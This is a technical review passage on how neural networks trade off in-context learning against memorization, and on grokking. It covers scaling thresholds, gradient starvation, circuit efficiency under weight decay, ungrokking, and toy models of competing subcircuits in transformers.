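Nguyen and Reddy tested these predictions on the original transformer, which is not built to keep the two solutions separate. They trained networks with different values of N and K and used the rise in ICL accuracy to find K* for each N. K* grew as N^1.41, compared with a predicted N^1.43. This is good evidence for the model, because the memorization exponent behind the prediction came from separate MLPs that had no attention layer and saw no context. But that exponent was rounded to 0.7, which is too imprecise to justify such a close match. Values of 0.67 and 0.73 also round to 0.7, and they would predict 1.49 and 1.37.

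Replacing all the items at every training step prevented memorization, so in-context learning (ICL) could be timed on its own. Across about 100 networks for each context length N, the median time to reach 95% accuracy on the ICL test grew in proportion to N, as predicted. The times also had the expected long tail. In a two-layer transformer, ICL also took time proportional to N to form.

Close to the threshold, chance differences between runs determined the outcome. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K = 9,666, each from different random starting values. Some acquired ICL fairly early, others still had not after about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between.

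In the model, this gap arises because I_K levels off. Suppose c₁ falls exponentially and I_K approaches a final value T. A network that needs I_K to reach half of T acquires ICL at time 0.69T, and one that needs 90% of T acquires it at 2.3T. A network that needs even slightly more than T never acquires it. Networks can therefore acquire ICL late only if the value they need is just below T.

Nguyen and Reddy tested the equations more directly by training other networks on contexts with exactly 50 labels of +1 and 50 of −1. In the standard data, these numbers vary from one context to the next. When they are fixed at 50, the 99 labels other than the copy's always add up to the opposite of the copy's label, so they no longer cancel on average. This changes the initial push on w from e^β to e^β − 1, which is zero at β = 0, so the starting point becomes a saddle.

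From this saddle, β and w can both become positive, which leads to ICL. They can also both become negative, so that attention avoids the copy and the model predicts the opposite of what the remaining labels suggest. This strategy favors the right answer only slightly.

In about 20 runs for each K, ICL failed far more often than with the standard data, and K* was much higher. Some networks got stuck at intermediate accuracies. The standard runs therefore succeed partly because of random variation in the label counts, which seems unrelated to copying.

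Another prediction concerns the period after ICL has formed. On the IWL test, the copy is missing, so attention settles on some other item, whose label is right half the time. The loss is close to zero when that label is right and about w when it is wrong, for an average of w/2. On the ICL test, the loss is about e^(−w). The two losses should therefore satisfy

IWL loss ≈ −½ ln(ICL loss).

An ICL loss of 0.01 corresponds to an IWL loss of 2.3, well above the 0.69 that guessing would give. Losses in the trained transformer followed this relation closely, which supports the assumption that the logits add. After ICL had faded, a similar formula held with the two losses swapped.

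These tests all vary the data or the starting point, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, directly changed how fast the network learned each solution. Their two-layer transformer predicted the next symbol in sequences from K random processes, and it began to generalize at about K = 94. When they weakened the gradient on one component of the generalizing subcircuit, leaving the network's architecture and capacity unchanged, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which process had produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. Both shifts fit a competition decided by learning speed, although the researchers also found signs of a second, much higher threshold that they attribute to capacity.

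### The memorization exponent

No theory explains the value of 0.7. This value means that when K doubles, the network needs about 19% fewer exposures to each item, even though the labels are random and one item gives no information about another.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found a similar effect in networks that memorized random labels for photographs. The number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy closely followed a + b/n, where n is the number of images. Their fitted values give about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000, so 16 times as much data increases total training time about tenfold, an average exponent of about 0.83. Under the formula, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The effect also appeared when the images were random pixels, so it does not require common structure in the inputs. Attri and Guth did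 not identify its cause.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models to generate small black-and-white images that obey a hidden rule. Here, by contrast, the time at which the models began to reproduce training images grew slightly faster than the number of those images, with an exponent of 1.14. This exponent describes only the onset of memorization, whereas the exponent for I_K(∞) covers the whole process, so the two are not strictly comparable.

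Still, we should not expect the figure of 1.43 to carry over to other networks. If the memorization time grows as K^ν and the formation time is proportional to N, the threshold K* grows as N^(1/ν). With ν = 1, doubling the context length would only double K*.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is the general term for one solution's success slowing the learning of another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features of the data slow the learning of rarer ones. A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the label. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, the example produces little gradient for learning the others.

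*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect with two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network then relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Neither longer training nor ordinary weight decay changed this.

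In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a two-class task with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. The proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights.

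This effect is stronger than the delay in Nguyen and Reddy's equations, where a starved solution keeps growing as long as some error remains and may eventually take over.

If gradient starvation is the cause, preserving some error should let the network learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits, which stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature. They used images of digits whose colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The network still learned to use colour, but it also learned the shapes of the digits. Because they tuned the penalty on the test conditions, the result shows that it can change what a network learns, but doesn't show how well it would work when the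 test conditions are unknown.

Gradient starvation can help or harm generalization. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, memorization starves ICL when K is below the threshold, and ICL starves memorization when K is above it.

### Races between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analysed a similar competition in gated deep linear networks, where gates that the experimenters set in advance switch parts of the network on or off for each input. A pathway is a route from input to output through open gates. All the pathways active for the same output share one error, the target minus the sum of their contributions, so a pathway that learns quickly leaves less error for the others to correct.

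The main example has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. The network must learn to send information from any input group to any output group, which makes M² combinations. It could use a separate hidden layer for each combination or one shared hidden layer for all of them. Either arrangement can reach zero training error, but every combination helps train the shared layer. According to the equations, when M = 10, the shared hidden weights grow 100 times as fast as separate hidden weights of the same size, and the shared pathway's input and output weights grow 10 times as fast. The shared pathway therefore dominates in a network that contains both kinds.

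The shared pathway also works for combinations that never appeared in training. When Saxe and colleagues trained the network on only a few combinations, the shared pathway had little speed advantage, and errors on the untrained combinations were large. Once training covered about 40% of all combinations, the shared pathway dominated reliably and the network generalized. Experiments with photographs and images of digits gave similar results, but only when the initial weights were small.

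As in Nguyen and Reddy's task, more varied training data favour the general solution by slowing the learning of the narrower one. Each separate pathway learns from a single combination, so its share of the training examples shrinks as combinations are added, while the shared pathway learns from all the examples.

### When competing solutions share weights

In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, the two solutions are trained on the same error but share no weights, so each can only slow the other. In the two-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, in-context learning (ICL) does share weights with the hybrid solution that later replaces it. They found that the second layer did almost the same job for both solutions, and that changes in the first layer caused the switch.

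Because of this sharing, a rival solution can help ICL form instead of hindering it. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data in which the labels changed from one context to the next, so that only ICL could work. Under the minimal model, this should help ICL, because memorization can no longer reduce c₁. Instead, training stalled on a long plateau. When they gave the network the second layer from a finished run on the standard data and kept it fixed, ICL formed quickly, because learning the hybrid had already built a component that ICL also needs.

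The hybrid could still block ICL if the hybrid formed first. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the hybrid could solve, then switched it to data that allowed both solutions. ICL appeared temporarily if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. Nguyen and Reddy's equations account for this blocking, but have no term for one solution helping the other.

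## What decides which solution is preferred in the end?

The training objective is the loss plus a weight penalty, so a slow solution can reach a lower total than a fast one by fitting the training data better, or by fitting them equally well with smaller weights. A better fit explains some cases where stored labels replace in-context learning. Smaller weights are the best-known explanation of grokking, where the memorizing network already answers every training example correctly.

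### When stored labels reach a lower loss

Training examples come from a finite pool, and a network that has stored facts about the pool can sometimes reach a loss that copying from the context cannot match. Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, a different group from the one that designed the handwritten-character task, built a simple model of this case. Each input is a context of labelled items followed by a query. One part of the model, g, sees only the query and keeps a separate estimate of the label for every possible query. The other part, h, outputs a weighted average of the labels in the context, with more weight on items that resemble the query. A gate s, between 0 and 1, combines the two:

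f = s·g + (1 − s)·h.

The gate can take a different value for each input.

The in-weights part, g, improves each time a query reappears. Suppose there are ten classes and an item's label never varies. A standard estimator that starts every label with half a count gives the right label a probability of (n + ½)/(n + 5) after n appearances. This probability rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.70 after 10 appearances and 0.996 after 1,000, while the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.36 and then to 0.0045.

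The in-context part, h, works for an item that has not appeared before, but wrong labels in the context keep its loss above a minimum, because the model limits how strongly h can favour a matching item over a non-matching one. If the limit is a factor of e², or about 7.4, and four of the eight labels in the context are wrong for the query, the wrong labels keep at least 12% of the weight. The loss then cannot fall below about 0.13, and the in-weights part does better after the query has appeared about 33 times. If only one label is wrong, the minimum loss is about 0.02, and the in-weights part needs about 230 appearances to do better. In-context prediction therefore has the lower loss while a class is rare, until enough examples have accumulated for stored labels to do better.

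A network in training has no direct access to its error on new data. Bryan Chan and colleagues show that a gate trained by gradient methods can still learn which part to use, because each new example tests the model before the model updates on it. The best fixed setting of the gate depends on which part has had the lower total loss so far, so the gate may switch well after the current losses cross. If h has been at its floor of 0.13 from the start, g's current loss falls below h's after 33 appearances, but its total loss does so only after about 160.

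They checked these predictions on a two-layer transformer with ten classes, five of which supplied 90% of the queries. The context was a single labelled item, which came from the query's class in 90% of the sequences. In the tests, they shifted the labels so that stored answers were wrong. Networks with larger training sets relied less on ICL, and they lost it sooner for the common classes than for the rare ones. Networks with intermediate-sized training sets used stored labels for common classes and the context for rare ones. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL last longer. Doubling the noise in the inputs, which makes items harder to memorize, made ICL persist at every training set size they tried.

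Those comparisons used separate networks with different amounts of data. Within individual training runs on handwritten characters, with 20 common classes and 1,603 rare ones, ICL on the rare classes appeared and then faded.

Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Gemini Nano 1, to memorize where eight people live. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models where each person lives, after stating a different, invented city in the prompt. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model gave the memorized city for two of the eight people and a garbled name for two others. This shows that memorized answers can override the context in a language model, but eight prompts are too few to show that the model weighs the two as the gate does.

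### When both could do equally well

If every context contains a match and the labels have no noise, both parts can bring the loss close to zero, so the model gives no clear prediction. Bryan Chan and colleagues trained transformers on such data for millions of steps. ICL persisted on the synthetic task. On handwritten characters, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

To predict these outcomes, they would have to know which method has the slightly lower loss, but they could not measure this reliably, since a transformer trained only on sequences with useful contexts may memorize the labels anyway. Attention may stay too spread out, which would leave ICL with a small permanent loss. This would fit the 2025 experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which ICL persists when the matching image is identical to the query. Another possibility is that the gate cannot change sharply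 between similar inputs, so inputs that favour stored labels also affect the choice for inputs similar to them.

Noisy labels can favour either copying the label from the context or using the stored label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and an item has its less common label with probability p. If the context and the correct answer always share the same random label, copying makes no errors, while the stored label is wrong with probability p. If their labels are drawn independently, copying is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the stored label is still wrong with probability p. For p = 0.1, the error rates in this second case are 18% for copying and 10% for the stored label.

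Bayesian accounts derive the preference from a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) give formulas in which a simpler general solution is favored early on, and a more complex memorizing solution overtakes it as evidence of the memorizing solution's lower loss accumulates. Carroll and colleagues point out that the main terms of their formula do not explain grokking, in which the later solution is simpler and fits the training data no better.

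### Circuit efficiency

For grokking, Varma and colleagues compare the size of the weights that the two solutions need. Increasing the logits after training accuracy reaches 100% usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A subcircuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

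Their explanation requires that the task allow both a memorizing and a generalizing subcircuit, that the generalizing one be more efficient, and that the network learn it more slowly. Without a generalizing subcircuit, the network has nothing to switch to. In the simulation with two lookup tables described earlier, removing either of the other two conditions prevented grokking. In the run that grokked, the memorizing table had twice the norm of the generalizing one for the same output, and one of the generalizing table's two factors started at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorizing table.

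### A two-circuit example

Suppose a generalizing subcircuit G and a memorizing subcircuit M produce identical logits on the training data, and the network combines them with strengths w_G and w_M. The training loss then depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, and the weight penalty determines how that sum is divided between them.

Let P_G and P_M be the norms of the two subcircuits at strength 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a subcircuit of strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P. With κ = 1 the norm is wP, and the penalty is proportional to

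w_G²P_G² + w_M²P_M².

At the minimum, moving a little strength from one subcircuit to the other must leave this total unchanged. The two derivatives, 2w_G P_G² and 2w_M P_M², are then equal, which gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)².

A subcircuit with half the norm therefore gets four times the strength. If P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and the strengths must add up to 5, the penalty term is 100 for memorization alone, 25 for the rule alone, and 20 when the rule has strength 4 and memorization has strength 1. The memorizing subcircuit keeps some strength because its penalty grows with the square of that strength, so a small amount adds almost no penalty.

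This agrees with a theorem that Varma and colleagues prove for penalties on the q-th power of the norm. When κ is less than q, the best strengths are proportional to

P^(−qκ/(q − κ)).

For a squared norm (q = 2) and κ = 1, the exponent is −2, so halving the norm multiplies the strength by 4. At κ = 1.2, the value in the simulation, the exponent is −3 and the factor is 8. At κ = 1.5, the factor is 64. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient subcircuit gets all the strength. The less efficient solution may keep a reduced share or disappear, depending on how output grows with the size of the weights.

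The theorem assumes that the subcircuits agree exactly on the training data and that their penalties add up. The second assumption would not hold if the subcircuits shared weights.

### The critical dataset size

Whether memorizing requires a larger weight norm than applying a general rule depends on the number of training examples, D. A network that has learned the rule will already give the right answer on an additional example, so the norm it needs to produce a given logit doesn't change with D. A memorizing network will usually get the new example wrong and must increase its weights to store the answer, so the norm it needs rises with D.

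For a handful of examples, storing the answers is probably cheaper than computing a rule. Varma and colleagues conclude that there should be a *critical dataset size*, D_crit, at which the two subcircuits are equally efficient:

P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

Their argument does not specify how fast P_M rises. To see what the condition implies, suppose that every stored example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, so that P_M² = cD. Then D_crit = P_G²/c, and for κ = 1 the ratio of strengths becomes

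w_G / w_M = D / D_crit.

At the critical size, the subcircuits would be equally strong, and with four times as many examples, the rule would be four times as strong as memorization. If a task has few possible inputs, even all of them together may number fewer than D_crit, and memorization would then remain the more efficient solution.

The strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties equally, so it cancels out of this comparison. Stronger decay can speed up a switch and reduce the logits, but it should not change D_crit.

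### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. They measured the efficiency of memorization alone by training networks on random labels. For the efficiency of the rule alone, they trained networks on large data sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the algorithm that networks are known to learn for this task. This algorithm represents numbers as angles and adds them using sines and cosines.

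They then varied the amount of data and the weight decay, and compared the norms of networks with similar logits. Memorizing more examples required a larger norm, while the norm required for the rule stayed flat. Efficiency also varied considerably between random starting points, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

The theory also predicts that a network will lose a general rule if its training set shrinks below D_crit. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all the sums until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums dropped sharply to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset remained perfect. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but that doesn't explain this loss, because the subset contained no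 new examples.

The curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. The transition point was also independent of weight decay in most of the other arithmetic and symbol-manipulation tasks tested. This is the most distinctive evidence for the theory, because one might expect stronger decay to preserve the rule.

Near D_crit, both subcircuits might instead contribute to the network's output. Varma and colleagues looked for *semi-grokking*, a late rise in test accuracy that stops partway. They trained ten networks at each of 20 data set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with clear semi-grokking, one of which reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

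This evidence is weaker. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, since the network could also end up relying entirely on the more efficient subcircuit. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training.

The two experiments give different estimates of the critical size, D_crit. A network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the complete rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues therefore call D_crit oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which of many possible subcircuits a network finds. A given run may not find the solution with the lowest objective.

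### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the original division experiment. Varma and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete, not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a regularizing effect that also favours the general rule, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would then slow as weight decay falls but would still happen at zero.

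Some theory supports such an effect. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs about networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. After such a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's logit lead over the other answers, relative to the size of the weights. This resembles a preference for efficiency, even without an explicit penalty.

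Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors can stop this process early. The errors arise because the logits keep growing after the model gets every training answer right. Computers store each number with limited precision, so adding a very small number to 1 can give exactly 1. With two possible answers and standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, the computed probability of the right answer becomes exactly 1 when its logit leads by 17. The loss on that example and the gradient on the right answer's logit are then both zero.

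Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on 40% of the sums in addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and it remained at chance on the rest. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, the same network grokked without any regularization. The norm of its weights rose substantially, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

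A rising norm is compatible with the idea of efficiency, because the weights can grow overall while the subcircuit that produces more logit per unit of norm gains a larger share of the output. Prieto and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of the separate solutions, so their experiments do not rule this out.

In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales the existing weights up or down. Networks then generalized without first overfitting, and one reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. Much of the usual delay before the general rule appears may therefore come from gradient starvation caused by the growth of the logits. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by counteracting that growth.

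Vaibhav Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, argue more strongly that neither weight decay nor falling norms explain grokking. They trained transformers on the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked a related task. The new networks generalized without weight decay and with rising norms, even with only 20% of the possible examples. Without the teacher, networks trained on 30% of the examples with no weight decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations. A teacher that has learned the rule supplies information that ordinary labels lack, so the result shows that a teacher can replace weight decay but is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

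### Other penalties and recent measurements

Training can penalize solutions by measures other than the squared norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking on addition modulo 97 with two other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many weights at zero. The other was the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices, which favours matrices built from few patterns. With the absolute-value penalty, the squared norm grew while the network generalized.

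Notsawo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training first fits the data and then moves towards a low penalty over a further period proportional to

1 / (learning rate × penalty strength).

If the solutions with a low penalty also generalize, this period is the grokking delay. In one of their tasks, recovering a list of numbers that are mostly zero, a shallow model never reached the right answer with the squared-norm penalty but did with the absolute-value penalty. Deeper linear models reached it with no explicit penalty. The eventually preferred solution therefore depends on the penalty and the architecture as well as on the data.

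Measurements from 2026 show how much weight decay matters in practice. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), in which networks learned modular addition and multiplication together, reports the following times to 90% test accuracy on addition:

| Weight decay | Steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 |
| 0 | Not observed |

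The time is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay when it is between 0.1 and 0.5, as the theorem of Notsawo and colleagues suggests. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of the five networks trained without weight decay generalized on addition modulo 31 within 15,000 epochs, while all the networks with weight decay that could fit the data did. Neither result rules out grokking without weight decay after longer training, since the original division run took about a million steps.

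A much smaller network, with about 12,000 weights, did sometimes grok without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that the network learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs with no decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01 and 90% at 0.1. At 1.0 it never did, because the penalty was too strong for it to learn the task. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which generalization can be delayed without weight decay, although regularization affects whether the network reaches a given test target.

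Falling norms are nevertheless common when networks grok in the usual way. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize, but networks whose norms fell faster generalized sooner. These are correlations, and the experiments with rising norms show that networks can grok without a falling norm.

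Varma and colleagues also apply the efficiency account to ICL. They expect weight decay to favour ICL over stored labels when the data set is large enough, because ICL works on new items, and they point out that ICL lasted when Singh and colleagues used weight decay in the 2023 transience experiments. Without weight decay, stored labels took over. If gradient descent itself has a regularizing effect, that effect must therefore favour the general solution in grokking and the narrower one in these experiments. Telling whether the same principle explains both would require measuring the efficiency of ICL and stored labels.

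## Why must the early solution be suppressed and not merely outgrown?

In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, the attention part and the MLP each add a logit to the output. Once in-context learning (ICL) has formed, it gives the right answer on nearly every training example. Memorizing the labels as well increases the total logit and lowers the loss further, but weakening ICL would raise the loss again. Based on training loss alone, the network should keep both solutions, so it is not obvious why ICL declines.

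### The late-stage loss

After ICL forms, nearly all of the attention rests on the copy of the target item, and the attention part adds a logit of w towards the right label. Let φ be the MLP's logit for the right label of an item. The loss on that item is ln(1 + e^(−(φ + w))), which is close to e^(−φ)e^(−w) when the total logit is large. Nguyen and Reddy average this over all the items and add an L2 penalty on w:

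L = c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2.

The quantity c₃ is the average of e^(−φ). It starts at about 1, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes the labels. The strength of the penalty is λ. Under gradient descent, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw.

If λ = 0, this rate is always positive. Memorization lowers c₃, which slows the growth of w but cannot reverse it, so ICL never fades.

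If λ is above 0, the upward push from the loss weakens as the MLP memorizes, while the penalty keeps pulling w down. The two balance when we^w = c₃/λ. The function that solves this equation is called the Lambert W function, so w follows W(c₃/λ). For λ = 0.001, it gives the following values:

| c₃ | c₃/λ | w | Training loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.0052 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.0017 |
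| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |

ICL almost disappears here while the training loss falls by a factor of more than 50. W equals 1 when c₃/λ is about 2.7, so ICL is already weak by the time c₃ falls to a few times λ. When Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs in isolation, c₃ fell below 0.00001, so even a penalty of about that size could eventually make ICL fade.

The fading also reinforces itself, because weaker ICL lets the MLP memorize faster, which weakens ICL further. The MLP memorizes at 0.5% of its normal rate when w is 5.2 and at 17% when w is 1.7. The penalty still limits how fast w declines. Even if the MLP suddenly fit every label perfectly, w would take 0.69/λ units of time to halve, or about 690 units for λ = 0.001.

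In their simulation of the minimal model, Nguyen and Reddy set the penalty to 0.001 for the two attention parameters and 10^(−10) for the MLP, so that fading would appear within a reasonable number of steps. They also varied the penalty on the attention layer of the full transformer and recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90% after reaching at least 99%. It fell sooner with heavier penalties. In some runs ICL formed but had not faded by the end of training, and in others it never formed.

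### Outgrown or suppressed

A network can fail an ICL test even if w has not shrunk. An MLP that has memorized its training labels still produces a logit for an item it has never seen, and this logit is as likely to favour the wrong label as the right one. If the logit has size 8 and w is 5, the MLP's logit outweighs the context's contribution whenever the two disagree, and accuracy is 50%. Removing the MLP's contribution would fully restore ICL, so the late solution has merely outgrown the early one. If w has fallen to 0.09, removing the MLP's contribution restores very little.

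Suppression and outgrowing can produce the same test curve, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. The distinction also matters for the theory, because a late solution can outgrow the early one just by producing larger logits, while suppression requires something that weakens the early solution.

A weight penalty could suppress the early solution, as could competition for a component that both solutions need but that cannot serve both at once. The early solution may also make errors on some of the training data, in which case the loss pushes it down on those examples. A weight penalty cannot be the only cause, because Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade without any regularization in their 2023 experiments. The minimal model's equation for w does not allow fading without a penalty, so the model must leave out something that happened in their network.

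### Errors on the training data

A small extension of the model shows how much errors can do. Suppose the early solution adds a logit of w towards the right label in 99% of the training examples and towards the wrong label in the other 1%. If it works alone, the loss is lowest when w is ln(99), or about 4.6. Now let stored labels add the same large logit φ towards the right answer in every example. The loss is then approximately

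e^(−φ) × (0.99e^(−w) + 0.01e^w),

which is lowest at w = ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. Errors therefore cost the early solution half its strength once the stored labels are in place. They do not remove it, however. The best w reaches zero only if the early solution is wrong half the time. The factor e^(−φ) also shrinks the gradient, so the decline from 4.6 to 2.3 becomes very slow as memorization improves.

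In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, the milder error mentioned earlier, in which attention stays too spread out for an exact match. An imperfect match still adds to the right answer's logit, so if the two solutions' logits add, the error creates no pressure to weaken ICL. The error could make the late solution preferable, but ICL would fade only if something forced a choice between the two.

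### When the network has to choose

A gate like the one in Bryan Chan and colleagues' model forces such a choice, because the shares it gives to the two solutions must add up to 1. Gibson and colleagues use a gate of this kind to explain how subcircuits compete. Suppose the two subcircuits give the right answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. With a gate, the loss is lowest, at 0.010, when the better subcircuit gets the whole share. The other subcircuit then contributes nothing to the output, although it is nearly always right. If the network added their logits instead, the combined probability would be 0.9995 and the loss 0.0005, so keeping both would be better than keeping one.

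The gate also affects learning, because a subcircuit's gradient is proportional to its share. A subcircuit that loses influence therefore also stops improving. Gibson and colleagues offer the gate as an intuitive picture of the competition and did not measure one in their trained transformer. But attention has a similar built-in limit. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that attends more to one position attends less to the others.

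### One layer shared, the other contested

Singh and colleagues (2025) found this kind of conflict in a trained network. Their transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP. They trained it on 12,800 characters obtained by rotating and flipping the original 1,623. The listed training settings include no weight penalty, so the explanation based on the Lambert W function probably does not apply.

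In this network, ICL takes two steps. In the first layer, "previous-token" heads copy information about each image to the label right after it. In the second layer, "induction" heads use that information to find the label whose image matches the query, and copy that label to the output.

The hybrid solution that later replaces ICL uses the second layer in almost the same way. Its heads still attend from the query to one of the labels and copy that label. In the first layer, however, the heads at the label positions now attend mostly to the label itself instead of the preceding image. The second layer therefore picks the label that went with the query's character during training, regardless of which image it is next to.

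Even in a run 16 times longer than the main one, accuracy was only 0.08% when the context didn't contain the right label, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

To confirm that the change took place in the first layer, Singh and colleagues swapped weights between checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. Apart from the flat stretch at the start, the combined networks reproduced the original rise and fall of ICL. The final second layer could therefore still perform ICL when combined with an earlier first layer, even though the final network no longer used it. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, behaviour hardly changed after that checkpoint.

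In the two-layer network, the hybrid depended heavily on the first layer. The hybrid's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's effect on what the second layer searches through, and to 59.3% when they removed its effect on what the second layer copies. Guessing would give 50%. But a network with only one layer learned the hybrid equally well, so the hybrid does not inherently need two layers. Its dependence on both probably comes from reusing the mechanisms of ICL.

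The hybrid can also develop without ICL. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous item, ICL never appeared, but the hybrid developed at about the usual pace. In another run, they disabled the three first-layer heads that had carried out ICL in the original network. Other heads carried it out instead, and ICL appeared slightly later and faded a little more slowly.

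The experiments show that the heads changed roles, but not whether they had to. With eight heads in the first layer, the network could in principle keep a few for ICL and use the rest for the hybrid.

Which layer changes also depends on the task. In Gibson and colleagues' transformer, the early solution estimates from the sequence which symbol tends to follow the current one, and the late solution identifies which of the memorized processes produced the sequence. When the late solution took over, the first layer still attended to the previous symbol, but the second layer switched from finding matches to averaging information over the whole sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that ICL also fades in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads, so a conflict over those heads cannot be the general cause.

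### A model of sharing and competition

Singh and colleagues summarized their findings in a toy model. Gradient descent adjusts four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, towards target lists marked with a star. The loss is

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products that take one number from each list, and ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. The first squared error is for ICL and the second is for the hybrid. Both contain b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The list a represents the first layer's role in ICL, and d represents its role in the hybrid.

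The two errors are multiplied, so either solution could bring the product to zero if the offset μ₁ were zero. With a positive offset, perfect ICL still leaves some loss, and only the hybrid can remove it. The last term, with strength α, raises the loss when a and d are both present.

A simplified version shows how the switch happens. Suppose b and c have already reached their targets, and measure the other lists in units that give each target a squared length of 1. If a has reached a fraction y of its target and d a fraction x, the loss becomes

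((1 − y)² + μ₁)(1 − x)² + αx²y².

Singh and colleagues set μ₁ and α to 0.1. ICL alone (y = 1, x = 0) has a loss of 0.1, as do both solutions together at full strength, while the hybrid alone has a loss of zero. Starting from ICL alone, the network can lower its loss by increasing x, and with y still at 1 the loss reaches 0.05 at x = 0.5. But as soon as x is above zero, the competition term pushes y down. A smaller y reduces the penalty on further growth in x, so x keeps growing and y keeps shrinking until only the hybrid is left.

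In this model, ICL fades only if the late solution is better and the two solutions compete. If α were zero, they could coexist with no loss, and nothing would push y down. If μ₁ were zero, ICL alone would have no loss, and nothing would push the network to develop the hybrid.

In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 numbers each and d had 160, because longer lists take longer to learn. ICL's error fell early and later rose again, as in the transformer. From some random starting points, however, the model stayed on its initial plateau. With μ₁ = 0, ICL persisted and d shrank to zero.

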